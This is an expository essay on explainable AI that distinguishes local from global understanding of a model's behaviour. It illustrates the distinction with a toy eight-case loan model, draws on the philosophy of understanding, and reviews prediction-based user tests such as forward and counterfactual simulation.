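# Measuring whether users understand how an AI system decides overall, as distinct from single outputs

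## One output and the whole pattern of outputs

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who work with them or are affected by their decisions. Most of this research develops methods for producing explanations, and a smaller part tests whether those explanations help people understand a system better. That understanding can be local or global. Local understanding is a user's grasp of why a model gave one particular output, while global understanding is a user's grasp of how the model's outputs depend on its inputs across the whole range of inputs. A user can have local understanding with almost no global understanding, so global understanding needs its own tests.

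A trained model can be treated here as a mathematical function, a rule f that assigns an output f(x) to every possible input x. The input might be a patient's record and the output a diagnosis, or the input a photograph and the output a label. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random also fits if its output is defined as a probability for each possible reply. Two models that give the same output for every input are the same function, even if they work quite differently inside, so a user who could predict the outputs of one could predict those of the other. Real models have far too many possible inputs to list, so it helps to start with a function small enough to write out in full.

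### A loan model with eight cases

Suppose a bank uses a model that takes in three yes/no facts about a loan application: whether the applicant has a prior default, whether the loan is large, and whether there is a co-signer. If there is a co-signer, the model refuses large loans and approves all others. If there is no co-signer, it refuses applicants with a prior default and approves all others. The three facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different applications, and the model refuses four of them.

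| Case | Prior default | Large loan | Co-signer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | approve |
| 2 | no | yes | no | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| 5 | no | no | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | refuse |

In case 3, an applicant with a prior default and no co-signer asks for a small loan, and the model refuses. The bank tells the applicant that the default was the reason and that a co-signer would have reversed the decision. Both statements are true, since the model would approve the same application without the default or with a co-signer. The applicant now understands this refusal about as well as anyone could.

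The applicant cannot tell from what the bank said how the model will treat a large loan with a co-signer. The refusal and the two statements about it fix three rows of the table and leave the other five open, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit them equally well. The applicant will probably choose the simplest, that the model refuses people who have defaulted unless somebody co-signs. That rule gives the right answer in six cases out of eight. It fails on both large loans with a co-signer, which the model refuses and the applicant would expect it to approve. This mistake can lose someone a loan. The model approves a large loan for someone with a clean record who applies alone, but refuses it if they add a co-signer, even though a co-signer would have got the first applicant approved.

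The bank's explanation was faithful, meaning that it accurately described what drove the output. But an accurate account of one row gives little information about the other rows.

### Local and global explanations

The bank offered a local explanation, which accounts for one output, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. The distinction is standard. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrated local explanation with a rejected loan application and global explanation with the key features governing galaxy formation.

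Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) names LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted techniques for interpreting opaque models, and both produce such scores.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, using only a few features and counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The formula holds only for cases similar to that patient's.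 Ribeiro and colleagues warn that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers against LIME when they need consistent explanations of a model's predictions overall.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. It then reveals the case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so each feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the output for this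 case. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only SHAP meets three conditions they considered desirable, including this exact sum.

The loan model is small enough to do this by hand. If a refusal counts as 1, an approval counts as 0, and all eight applications are equally common, the average output is 0.5. The output for the refused applicant is 1, so the three scores must add up to the difference, 0.5. If the prior default comes first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the model refuses three of the four applicants who have defaulted. If the default comes last, it rises from 0.5 to 1. Averaging the rise over all six orders gives the default a score of +0.375. The missing co-signer gets +0.25 and the small size of the loan gets −0.125.

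The last score, −0.125, is for loan size, which makes no difference for applicants without a co-signer. It gets a score because SHAP averages in applications that do have a co-signer, where size alone decides the outcome. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) analyses this kind of model, in which one feature switches between two formulas. It proves that SHAP can credit features that play no part in the case at hand, even with exact computation and statistically independent features, and it finds the same fault in LIME. The score may carry a little global information, but a user who reads it can't tell whether it concerns applications like this one or quite different ones.

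The most complete global explanation of a model is its full rule. The loan model's rule fits in two sentences, but the rules of most models in use are too long to write out, so practitioners rely on summaries. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists two common ones. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's predictions change, on average, as one feature changes. Permutation importance measures how much each feature contributes to the model's overall accuracy by shuffling that feature's values and measuring the drop in accuracy. A third summary ranks features by the average size of their SHAP scores over a whole dataset. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) illustrates how much such a ranking can differ from the explanation of a single case. Interest rates might matter most for predicting mortgage defaults in general, while the decisive feature for one client was an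 unusually high ratio of debt to income.

Summaries of this kind can hide how features interact. Averaged over the eight loan applications, the SHAP scores are highest for prior default and loan size, at 0.25 each, and lowest for the co-signer, at 0.125. The partial dependence plot for the co-signer is a flat line because the model refuses half of the applications with a co-signer and half of those without. Whether there is a co-signer determines which of the two rules applies, but an applicant could reasonably conclude from the plot that co-signers hardly matter. So a person can receive a correct global explanation and still not understand how the model decides overall. Finding out whether they do requires testing them.

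### Mental models

A user's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do, is usually called a mental model. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes how people form mental models of AI systems by interacting with them, and how their prior knowledge and expectations shape those models.

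A user's mental model of a system doesn't have to resemble its machinery. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that nobody has to know the thermodynamics of a refrigerator to form a working idea of its controls. The user does need to be able to work out what would happen if they turned a dial. By that standard, even a very complicated system can be easy to grasp. Their example is a large language model that sorts social media posts into political and non-political. Most people could predict its answers quite well without knowing anything about its hundreds of billions of parameters. The loan model, by contrast, has only three inputs and a two-sentence rule, but an intelligent applicant can easily get the rule wrong.

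A good mental model should be right most of the time, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) adds that it should also include the system's limits and boundary conditions. The refused applicant's mental model falls short here because it does not include any change for large loans. Users make similar mistakes with current systems. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a file called .gitignore to list files that the version-control software should skip. If the programmer assumes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files either, confidential data may end up with an outside company.

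Mental models cannot be observed directly, as *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) notes, so researchers have to infer them from what people do. They have used interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting, rating scales and prediction tests. Sanchez and colleagues object that each of these methods rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare across studies. This objection is important for global understanding because a user might draw a sensible diagram of the loan model and still mispredict case 6, or predict all eight cases correctly and be unable to state the rule.

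### Who needs the whole pattern

Whether people need global understanding of a model depends on their purpose. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, they need global understanding when they want to gain scientific knowledge or detect bias, and local understanding when they have to justify a specific decision.

An auditor is the clearest case of someone who needs a global explanation. Each refusal in the loan table has an acceptable reason when viewed alone, either a default or the size of the loan. The auditor has to compare cases to discover that having a co-signer can lead to the refusal of an application that would otherwise have been approved. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), from the research body Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), likens a global explanation to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists dosages, counter-indications and side effects.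 A clinician choosing when to use a diagnostic tool wants that kind of explanation, because the choice depends on how the tool behaves with kinds of patient the clinician has yet to see. When looking at one patient's result, the same clinician has a local question.

A refused applicant usually also wants to know why their own application was refused, and European law now gives some applicants a right to an answer. In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), an Austrian mobile telephone operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, clear enough for them to understand and challenge it.

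Local understanding is generally enough for the applicant to contest or repair that one decision, but it isn't enough for planning ahead. Suppose the person with the prior default applies for a larger loan a year later, with the co-signer the bank had recommended, and the model rejects that application too.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also classified the ways to test whether an explanation works, and researchers still use their classification. In one type, application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. For the loan model, loan officers could handle actual applications while the researcher records whether the explanations help them spot discrimination. This gives the most direct evidence, but it takes up experts' scarce time and the experiments need careful design.

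Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified version of the real task. For example, members of the public might see a few loan decisions with explanations and then predict the output for a new application, a test called forward simulation. Such studies are cheaper, can recruit many more participants, and let the researcher control how hard the task is. But the researcher has to argue that the simple task preserves what matters in the real one.

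Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for clarity, such as the number of features in a formula or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments have shown that people can interpret the type of model in question. The loan rule would score very well on a measure of length, but that score would not show whether an applicant who has seen one refusal could reconstruct the rule. Global understanding is a state of a person, so only application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation can measure it.

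They are also rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the whole, had actually carried one out. The figure is probably too low, because the search looked for particular phrases in titles and abstracts and would miss user studies described in other words. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found evaluations with users in one paper out of five. By either count, most explanation methods are published without a test on the people they are for. Not all of the 128 papers tested understanding, either. Many simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, yes or no. That measures felt understanding, which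 is how well people say they understand, but doesn't show whether they could have predicted the model's next output.

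## What it is to understand a model as a whole

To test whether people understand a model, a researcher needs some idea of what counts as understanding it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have argued for decades about what counts as understanding, mostly with scientific theories, engines and historical events in mind. Two of their notions correspond closely to local and global understanding.

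### Understanding why, and understanding a system

Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, compares the sentences "Mary understands why the coffee spilled" and "Mary understands the New York City subway system." Philosophers call the first kind of understanding understanding-why. They call the second objectual understanding, because its object is a thing or a subject matter rather than a single fact.

Philosophers define objectual understanding in slightly different words. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), defines it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about a subject. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cites two more definitions. Linda Zagzebski defines it as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole, and John Greco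 as knowing a system of dependence relations. Grimm adds that the parts must be able to take on different values. A trained model fits these descriptions well, since its inputs and output can vary and the output depends on the inputs.

Grimm compares the "grasping" involved in understanding to working a lever to find out what moves, rather than to seizing a baseball. A person who grasps a system can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect another, and a researcher can test that ability. The same ability separates understanding from knowing a fact. Somebody who hears from a reliable witness that a knee knocked the table knows why the coffee spilled, but may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm concludes that understanding why something happened also means understanding a structure,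 though a very small one that covers what made the difference between a spill and no spill.

### Páez's argument

Researchers in explainable AI usually treat explaining a decision and making the whole model transparent as separate goals. Páez argues that they cannot be entirely separate:

1. To understand why a model gave an output, a person must be able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. Answering what-if questions takes some understanding of the system that produced the output.
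3. So understanding one output takes some understanding of the model, and understanding-why is a local form of objectual understanding.

Páez supports the premise about what-if questions with the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. The man knows why the earth is warming, but in Páez's view he doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

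How much a short explanation conveys depends on what the listener already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic" to show how easily understanding can pass from one person to another. The listener already knows how traffic works, and so can answer what-if questions without help, such as whether the colleague would have been on time on an empty road, which makes the example consistent with the premise. A loan applicant who has no idea how the model works can't answer such questions about it from the words "prior default".

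Philosophers also disagree about what kind of ability this is. Sullivan (2018) argues that the abilities to draw conclusions and answer questions come with ordinary knowledge and are not practical know-how. A researcher can leave this question open, because on either view the ability shows in people's answers.

The premise that answering what-if questions takes knowledge of the wider system is harder to defend. Páez again uses the climate as an example, arguing that nobody can work out the effect of another Krakatoa without some grasp of the atmosphere's structure and chemistry. But that question concerns conditions far from the present ones, and questions close to the actual case may need much less knowledge. The refused applicant in case 3 of the loan table believes that the model refuses people with a prior default unless somebody co-signs. If any one of the three facts in that application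 changes, the applicant predicts the new output correctly. If two facts change, the applicant is right about two of the three possible combinations. If all three change, the applicant is wrong. So a person can correctly answer every nearby what-if question about a decision and still have a false view of the model.

Páez could reply that the conclusion requires only "some degree" of objectual understanding, which the applicant has because the actual case and its three neighbours are part of the model's overall behaviour. This reply works, but it makes the conclusion modest. It shows that local understanding is part of global understanding, but not how large a part. A case and its neighbours make up half of the loan model's table, but only 21 of more than a million possible cases for a model with twenty yes/no inputs.

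### Learning by trying out inputs

Many explanation tools let people change an input and see what happens to the output. Páez argues that this gives users only generalisations from a few trials and is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, which is purely theoretical and starts from knowledge of how the model works.

That is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper, where Páez says that adjusting a lever or an input variable is an obvious source of causal knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes manipulation as a possible way to grasp causal structure directly.

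Experimenting should work even better with a trained model than with most systems. Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without Krakatoa, but anyone with access to the loan model can answer a what-if question by running the same application again with a co-signer. A user could go through the whole table in eight trials, which would leave no untested cases to generalise to.

Páez is right that users have a weak basis for generalising when a model is large. Twenty yes/no inputs can be combined in about a million ways, so a hundred trials cover about one combination in ten thousand, and the user has to guess the rest. Getting an answer from the model is also different from being able to give it oneself, so a test of understanding has to measure what the user can do without the model.

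### Whether the picture has to be true

Knowledge has to be true, so nobody can know that a co-signer helps if one doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also has to be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats the question separately for understanding-why and objectual understanding.

The requirement seems most plausible for understanding-why. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. They clearly don't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

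Descriptions of whole subjects are often false but useful. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points and ignores the long-range forces between them, yet physicists use it to explain how real gases behave. Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science gives us understanding through such idealizations. In earlier work that Páez quotes, Elgin calls them "felicitous falsehoods". On this view, a model can be "true enough" if it is approximately true, its errors are irrelevant, or it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. Other philosophers take a middle position and require only the central beliefs to be true.

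The debate matters for AI because many global explanations are deliberate simplifications. One example is a surrogate model, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez compares some surrogates to the extremely simple, highly idealized toy models used in science. He describes how these surrogates can give non-experts a global understanding of an opaque model.

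The refused applicant's rule would be a reasonable surrogate for the loan model. It matches six of the eight rows, and if only two in every hundred applications were for large loans with a co-signer, it would match 98% of the bank's decisions. That is accurate enough to estimate how many applications the bank will refuse next month. But the rule is wrong in the one case that matters to somebody about to request a large loan with a co-signer. Judging a surrogate therefore requires saying which inputs matter and for what purpose. As Páez stresses, users also need to know where a surrogate fails, because otherwise it may mislead them.

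Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, which is useful when designing a test. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out, and the streets are the object. A surrogate is likewise a vehicle for understanding the original model. Even if a user learns the surrogate perfectly, the researcher still has to compare the user's predictions with the original model's outputs, because comparing them with the surrogate's outputs would only show that the user has learned the surrogate.

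Understanding does require some truth, though. Grimm imagines a shaman in the coffee shop who believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it to spill. The belief fits with everything else he thinks, and he can use it to answer what-if questions. He would say that if he hadn't willed it, the coffee would have stayed in the cup. Grimm calls this subjective understanding, whereas objective understanding also requires the picture to be more or less correct. The shaman has more than a feeling of understanding, because his account is connected and yields predictions, but only checking those predictions would reveal his mistake. A user can likewise be confident in a coherent but wrong account of a model.

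How a person arrived at a correct picture matters less. Kvanvig describes a history book whose contents are true only by accident, and argues that a careful reader could still understand its subject. Pritchard disagrees, because the book's author made the facts up. A researcher who tests users can leave this dispute open, because someone who hit on the loan model's rule by luck will predict its outputs as well as someone who worked it out. Luck distorts test results only when people guess individual answers, and asking more questions reduces that problem.

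### Purpose, behaviour and mechanism

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld distinguish functional from mechanistic understanding. We can explain an alarm clock's beeping mechanistically, by saying that a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, or functionally, by saying that its owner set it to wake her up. They argue that people can understand something functionally without paying attention to the mechanism. Páez reviews evidence that functional reasoning is less demanding and that people often prefer it.

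In discussions of AI, "functional" has a slightly different meaning. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes a functional mental model as one that is enough to operate something. A person with a functional mental model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. A structural mental model also includes the closed circuit and the heated filament. "Functional" here refers to the switch's behaviour, whereas in the alarm clock example it refers to purpose. Páez uses the word for both a model's purpose and the relation between its inputs and outputs.

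Global understanding means grasping how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, so it is functional, like knowing that a switch turns on a light. Páez thinks explainable AI should aim for more than functional understanding, because settling for it means trusting the model like an oracle. Past accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's patterns will hold when the data change, and it doesn't help anyone decide who is to blame for an unexpected and harmful decision.

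These are good reasons for investigators to look inside a model, but weaker reasons to make knowledge of the mechanism part of global understanding. Knowing that a model has usually been right is much less than knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. A user who knew only the loan model's track record would have no idea that a co-signer can lead to a refusal, but a user with global understanding would know this.

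Knowing a model's mechanism doesn't guarantee that someone understands its behaviour. Páez points out that examining a deep neural network's structure, all its weights and its training data is not enough to understand its specific decisions. A user can also predict a model's outputs without knowing which mechanism produces them, because two models can compute the same function through quite different mechanisms.

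### Two accounts built for measurement

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding as a set of abilities, sorted into six clusters. Unlike most philosophical accounts of understanding, this one was designed with experiments in mind. The paper's example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the abilities apply easily to the loan model too.

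| Ability | What the person can do | A possible task with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Read an output correctly | Say what "refuse" means for an application |
| Assessing | Notice when an output or the system is inadequate | Judge whether the refusal in case 6 is reasonable |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for an input | Predict the output for case 6 |
| Intervening | Find a change that achieves a goal | Find the one change that would get case 8 approved |
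| Explaining | Give causes or describe how the system works | Say when adding a co-signer leads to a refusal |
| Designing | Specify a system that meets given requirements | Write a program that gives the right output in all eight cases |

Abilities later in the list tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. A person without financial expertise might be able to explain a refusal but not assess whether it was appropriate.

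Speith and colleagues recommend testing whichever abilities the purpose requires. In their example, a rejected job applicant who wonders whether the decision was fair needs to assess that one output. An auditor who checks whether the system is fair overall needs to assess its statistical behaviour and reliably predict that it will remain fair. They also note that people can learn to predict a system by observing its inputs and outputs, without knowing its components. Intervening usually requires more, because a person has to reason backwards from the desired output to the variables that would produce it. In case 8, the intervention that works is asking for a small loan, since neither clearing the default nor dropping the co-signer would help.

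Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure because people can have a sense of understanding without any of these abilities. They discuss the objection that abilities are a consequence of understanding, not understanding itself. For example, someone might understand a system but lack the language to explain it. They accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but defend their account as useful for research. That seems reasonable, although it means users can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of understanding.

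*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One of the paper's examples is the English present progressive, as in "she is reading". Native speakers know intuitively when to use it but often can't explain their choice, so they have deep enabledness and shallow comprehension. A learner of English may have the reverse, knowing the rule well but failing to produce correct sentences spontaneously in conversation.

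Under this model, a researcher would test both what people can do and what they can put into words. To measure enabledness, the researcher starts with tasks very similar to those in the explanation, then modifies them to see whether people can apply what they have learned more flexibly. To measure comprehension, the researcher asks people to summarise what they know or explain how they did a task. A person who succeeds at the task but can't explain it probably has shallow comprehension. Response times and error rates show how automatic the knowledge has become.

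Buschmeier and colleagues also apply their model to a bank loan. They imagine a client who knows little about how banks decide and whose request the system has just rejected. The client asks what would happen with a different income, loan amount or term, and learns from the answers that the inputs are not necessarily independent and that small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. With more experimenting, the client becomes better at predicting how the decision will change. The client gains understanding by the kind of tinkering that Páez dismissed.

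The two accounts would lead to different experiments. A researcher who follows Speith and colleagues might measure only prediction, if that suits the purpose. A researcher who follows Buschmeier and colleagues would also ask for an explanation and could then report any gap between the two results. However, comprehension and enabledness are difficult to separate. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, and they expect extreme mismatches to be rare.

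### Three hard cases

Suppose someone has memorised the loan table without noticing any pattern. They can predict every output and, by going through the rows from memory, find the change that would get case 8 approved. If global understanding is a grasp of how outputs depend on inputs, it is hard to deny that this person has it, even though it feels wrong to say that they understand the model. Buschmeier and colleagues argue that rote learning cannot produce deep enabledness, because that requires flexible use in different contexts. But the loan model has only eight possible inputs, so there are no new ones on which the memoriser could fail. The memoriser has all the information about what the model will do and lacks only a short description of the pattern.

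Larger models have too many inputs for anyone to memorise them all, so people can memorise only the cases they have seen. A person who had memorised five rows of the loan table and tossed a coin for the other three would get 6.5 out of eight right on average, while the refused applicant's rule gets six. But that person would do no better than chance on the three rows they had not memorised. A researcher can therefore tell memory from a grasp of the pattern by asking about inputs the person has not seen.

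A person may also predict well using a wrong rule, as some participants in experiments do. How much this matters depends on what is wrong with the rule. For example, a user might believe that the bank runs one program for applications with a co-signer and another for the rest, when it actually runs a single program for all of them. If this user expects the right output in every case, they are wrong only about the mechanism, and their global understanding is complete.

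The refused applicant's rule predicts the wrong output only for large loans with a co-signer. A researcher who left those loans out of the test would give the applicant full marks. That score would be accurate for the inputs tested, but it would be a mistake to report it as a result about the whole model. The same person can have complete global understanding over one range of inputs and partial understanding over a wider one.

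An employee might be able to recite a model's forty-page rule but need an hour to work out a single case. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a similar case, a language learner who knows the grammar but can't use it in conversation. They call this inert knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Stuart holds in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) that practical understanding requires learnable, task-specific skills. The employee seems to lack the skill of applying the rule.

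A researcher should first find out whether more time helps. Someone who only parrots the rule will fail however long they have, and Speith and colleagues suggest catching parroting by asking people to reformulate an explanation. The slow employee eventually gets the right answer, and whether that is good enough depends on the use. An auditor may be able to spend an hour on each case, but a clinician with a patient waiting cannot. Páez complained that time had been entirely neglected, since none of the explanation methods in a large 2018 survey came with experiments on how long people need to understand the simplified model.

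### A working definition

These cases are easier to handle if understanding comes in degrees. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating objectual understanding*, proposes that a person who is sufficiently committed to a theory of some subject understands it to the degree that they can make use of the theory, that it answers to the facts, and that their commitment to it is justified. For a user and a model, a prediction test measures use and fit with the facts together, since it checks what the user can do with their mental model against what the model really does. The following definition is narrower than Baumberger's, but a researcher can apply it:

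A user has global understanding of a model to the degree that they can predict its outputs across a stated range of inputs without running it. The test uses inputs from that range that the user has not seen, including altered versions of familiar ones. Success is the share of predictions the user gets right, within a stated time and with stated aids, compared with the share they would get by always giving the same answer.

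By this definition, the refused applicant understands the loan model as a whole poorly. The bank's explanation covered cases 1, 3 and 7, which leaves five unseen applications. The applicant's rule predicts three of them correctly, the same number as answering "refuse" every time. If the range excludes large loans with a co-signer, three unseen applications remain. The applicant predicts all three correctly, while giving the same answer every time would get at most two right.

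## Predicting what the model will do

The most direct way to test global understanding is to ask users to predict a model's outputs. Their scores depend on what the researcher asks, what they can see while answering, and how they could succeed without understanding the model.

### Forward, relative and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the user sees an input and predicts the model's output. For the loan model, the input might be an application for a large loan from someone with a clean record and a co-signer. The correct prediction is that the model will refuse the loan.

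Relative simulation is a variant in which the user sees several inputs and picks the one the model scores highest. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes it in a survey of 97 user studies. The loan model would need to output a risk score for this task, since approvals and refusals alone cannot rank four applicants. A user who knew that a prior default raises the score could then often pick the highest-scoring applicant without knowing what score leads to a refusal. Relative simulation therefore tests whether users know how a model ranks cases, which is less than knowing what it will decide.

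In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a change to the input. Suppose the model has refused a large loan to an applicant with a prior default and no co-signer, and the user predicts what it would do if the applicant added a co-signer. The model would still refuse, because it refuses all large loans with a co-signer. A user who has learned from an earlier case that a co-signer reverses a refusal will wrongly predict an approval. The loan table has four applications without a co-signer, and this user is right about the effect of adding one for the two small loans and wrong for the two large ones.

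A what-if question about a single case tests local understanding, so a researcher testing global understanding has to ask such questions about cases from across the range of inputs.

Researchers also phrase these questions differently. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), users only say whether the model's prediction will fall or not. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that users edit the input themselves until the output changes. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because guessing succeeds at different rates. Someone who guesses whether the output changes will be right about half the time if half of the changes flip it. In the example above, only clearing the default would reverse the refusal, so someone who picked one of the three facts at random would succeed a third of the time.

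### Knowing the truth without knowing the model

All of these tests score the user against the model. With N test items, the user's accuracy in forward simulation is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[uₖ = f(xₖ)]

where uₖ is the user's prediction for input xₖ, f(xₖ) is the model's output, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The true answer does not appear in the formula. If the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the right prediction is "wolf".

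People often know the subject, so they can predict many of a model's outputs without understanding the model. Suppose a model that labels photographs of huskies and wolves is right 85% of the time. Someone who can tell the animals apart but knows nothing about the model would score 85% by predicting the correct label for every photograph. The researcher can prevent this by choosing test photographs so that the model is wrong on half of them. The same person would then score 50%, no better than chance.

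This works for people with imperfect knowledge too. Let p be the share of test items on which the model is right and t the probability that the user knows the true answer. If there are only two possible answers, a user who always gives what they believe to be the true one has an expected score of

p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − t).

With p = 0.85 and t = 0.9, the user scores 78% without understanding the model. With p = 0.5, the user scores 50% whatever t is.

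However, the formula assumes that the user is equally likely to know the right answer whether the model is right or wrong, but people and models often find the same items hard, such as blurred photographs. If the user recognises 95% of the animals that the model labels correctly but only 70% of those that it gets wrong, their score on a balanced test is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 62.5%. So a score somewhat above 50% is weak evidence of understanding.

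Another approach is to measure what people can predict before they learn anything about the model. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment that began with such a test, to account for participants' intuitions. Any later improvement then cannot come from what they already knew. Researchers can also use invented data, about which nobody has prior knowledge.

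### Showing or withholding the explanation

Researchers testing whether explanations help users have to decide whether users can see them during the test. Showing explanations only in a learning phase tests what people have learned about the model, while showing one with each test item tests how well people read explanations.

SHAP scores for the loan model illustrate the difference. For every application in the table, they add up to +0.5 if the model refuses and −0.5 if it approves. A user who had learned only to add up the scores would predict all eight outputs correctly, but would have no basis for predicting them without the scores.

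Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation gave users both the input and an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that this makes the task trivial for many methods, such as LIME, which displays the model's predicted probability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, make the same point with an imaginary method whose explanations encode only the model's answer. This method would get a perfect score without teaching users anything about how the model works.

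Withholding explanations makes the test depend on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned until the prediction phase. Colin and colleagues addressed this by letting participants look back at the training examples during the test.

### Running a model by hand

Researchers can show users the entire model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) did this with 1,000 participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with three models trained on invented data with two to five input numbers. The models were a decision tree, drawn as a flow chart; a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold;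 and a small neural network with three units in its hidden layer. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic.

After working out the output for one input, participants saw a slightly altered input and had to say what the new output would be. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for new ones. On each task, half of the correct answers were "yes", and altering the input changed the output in half of the questions, so neither guessing nor always answering "no change" would score above 50%.

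| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

*Correct answers out of 930.*

People did best with decision trees on both tasks. With the neural network, they beat chance on the original input but not on the altered one. Some needed more than half an hour to work through the network's arithmetic. Accuracy with decision trees fell as the number of steps to the answer rose, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend like this within the other two types of model.

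These results are weak evidence of global understanding. Someone can fill in a worksheet correctly without noticing any pattern in how the outputs depend on the inputs. The working definition requires users to predict outputs without running the model, but these participants were running it by hand. The what-if question comes closer to testing global understanding for the regression and the network, because people had to judge the effect of a change without redoing the calculation. Slack and colleagues describe both tasks as tests of local interpretability.

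The experiment does show that full access to a model is not enough to predict its behavior. People who could see every weight of a tiny network still could not reliably say how a small change to the input would affect the output.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal wanted to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They combined four controls that no earlier study had used together:

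- The explained examples were different from the test items, so that explanations could not give away the answers.
- Users first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which provided a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half.
- Users had to make a prediction for every item. Otherwise, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs could look better than it is.

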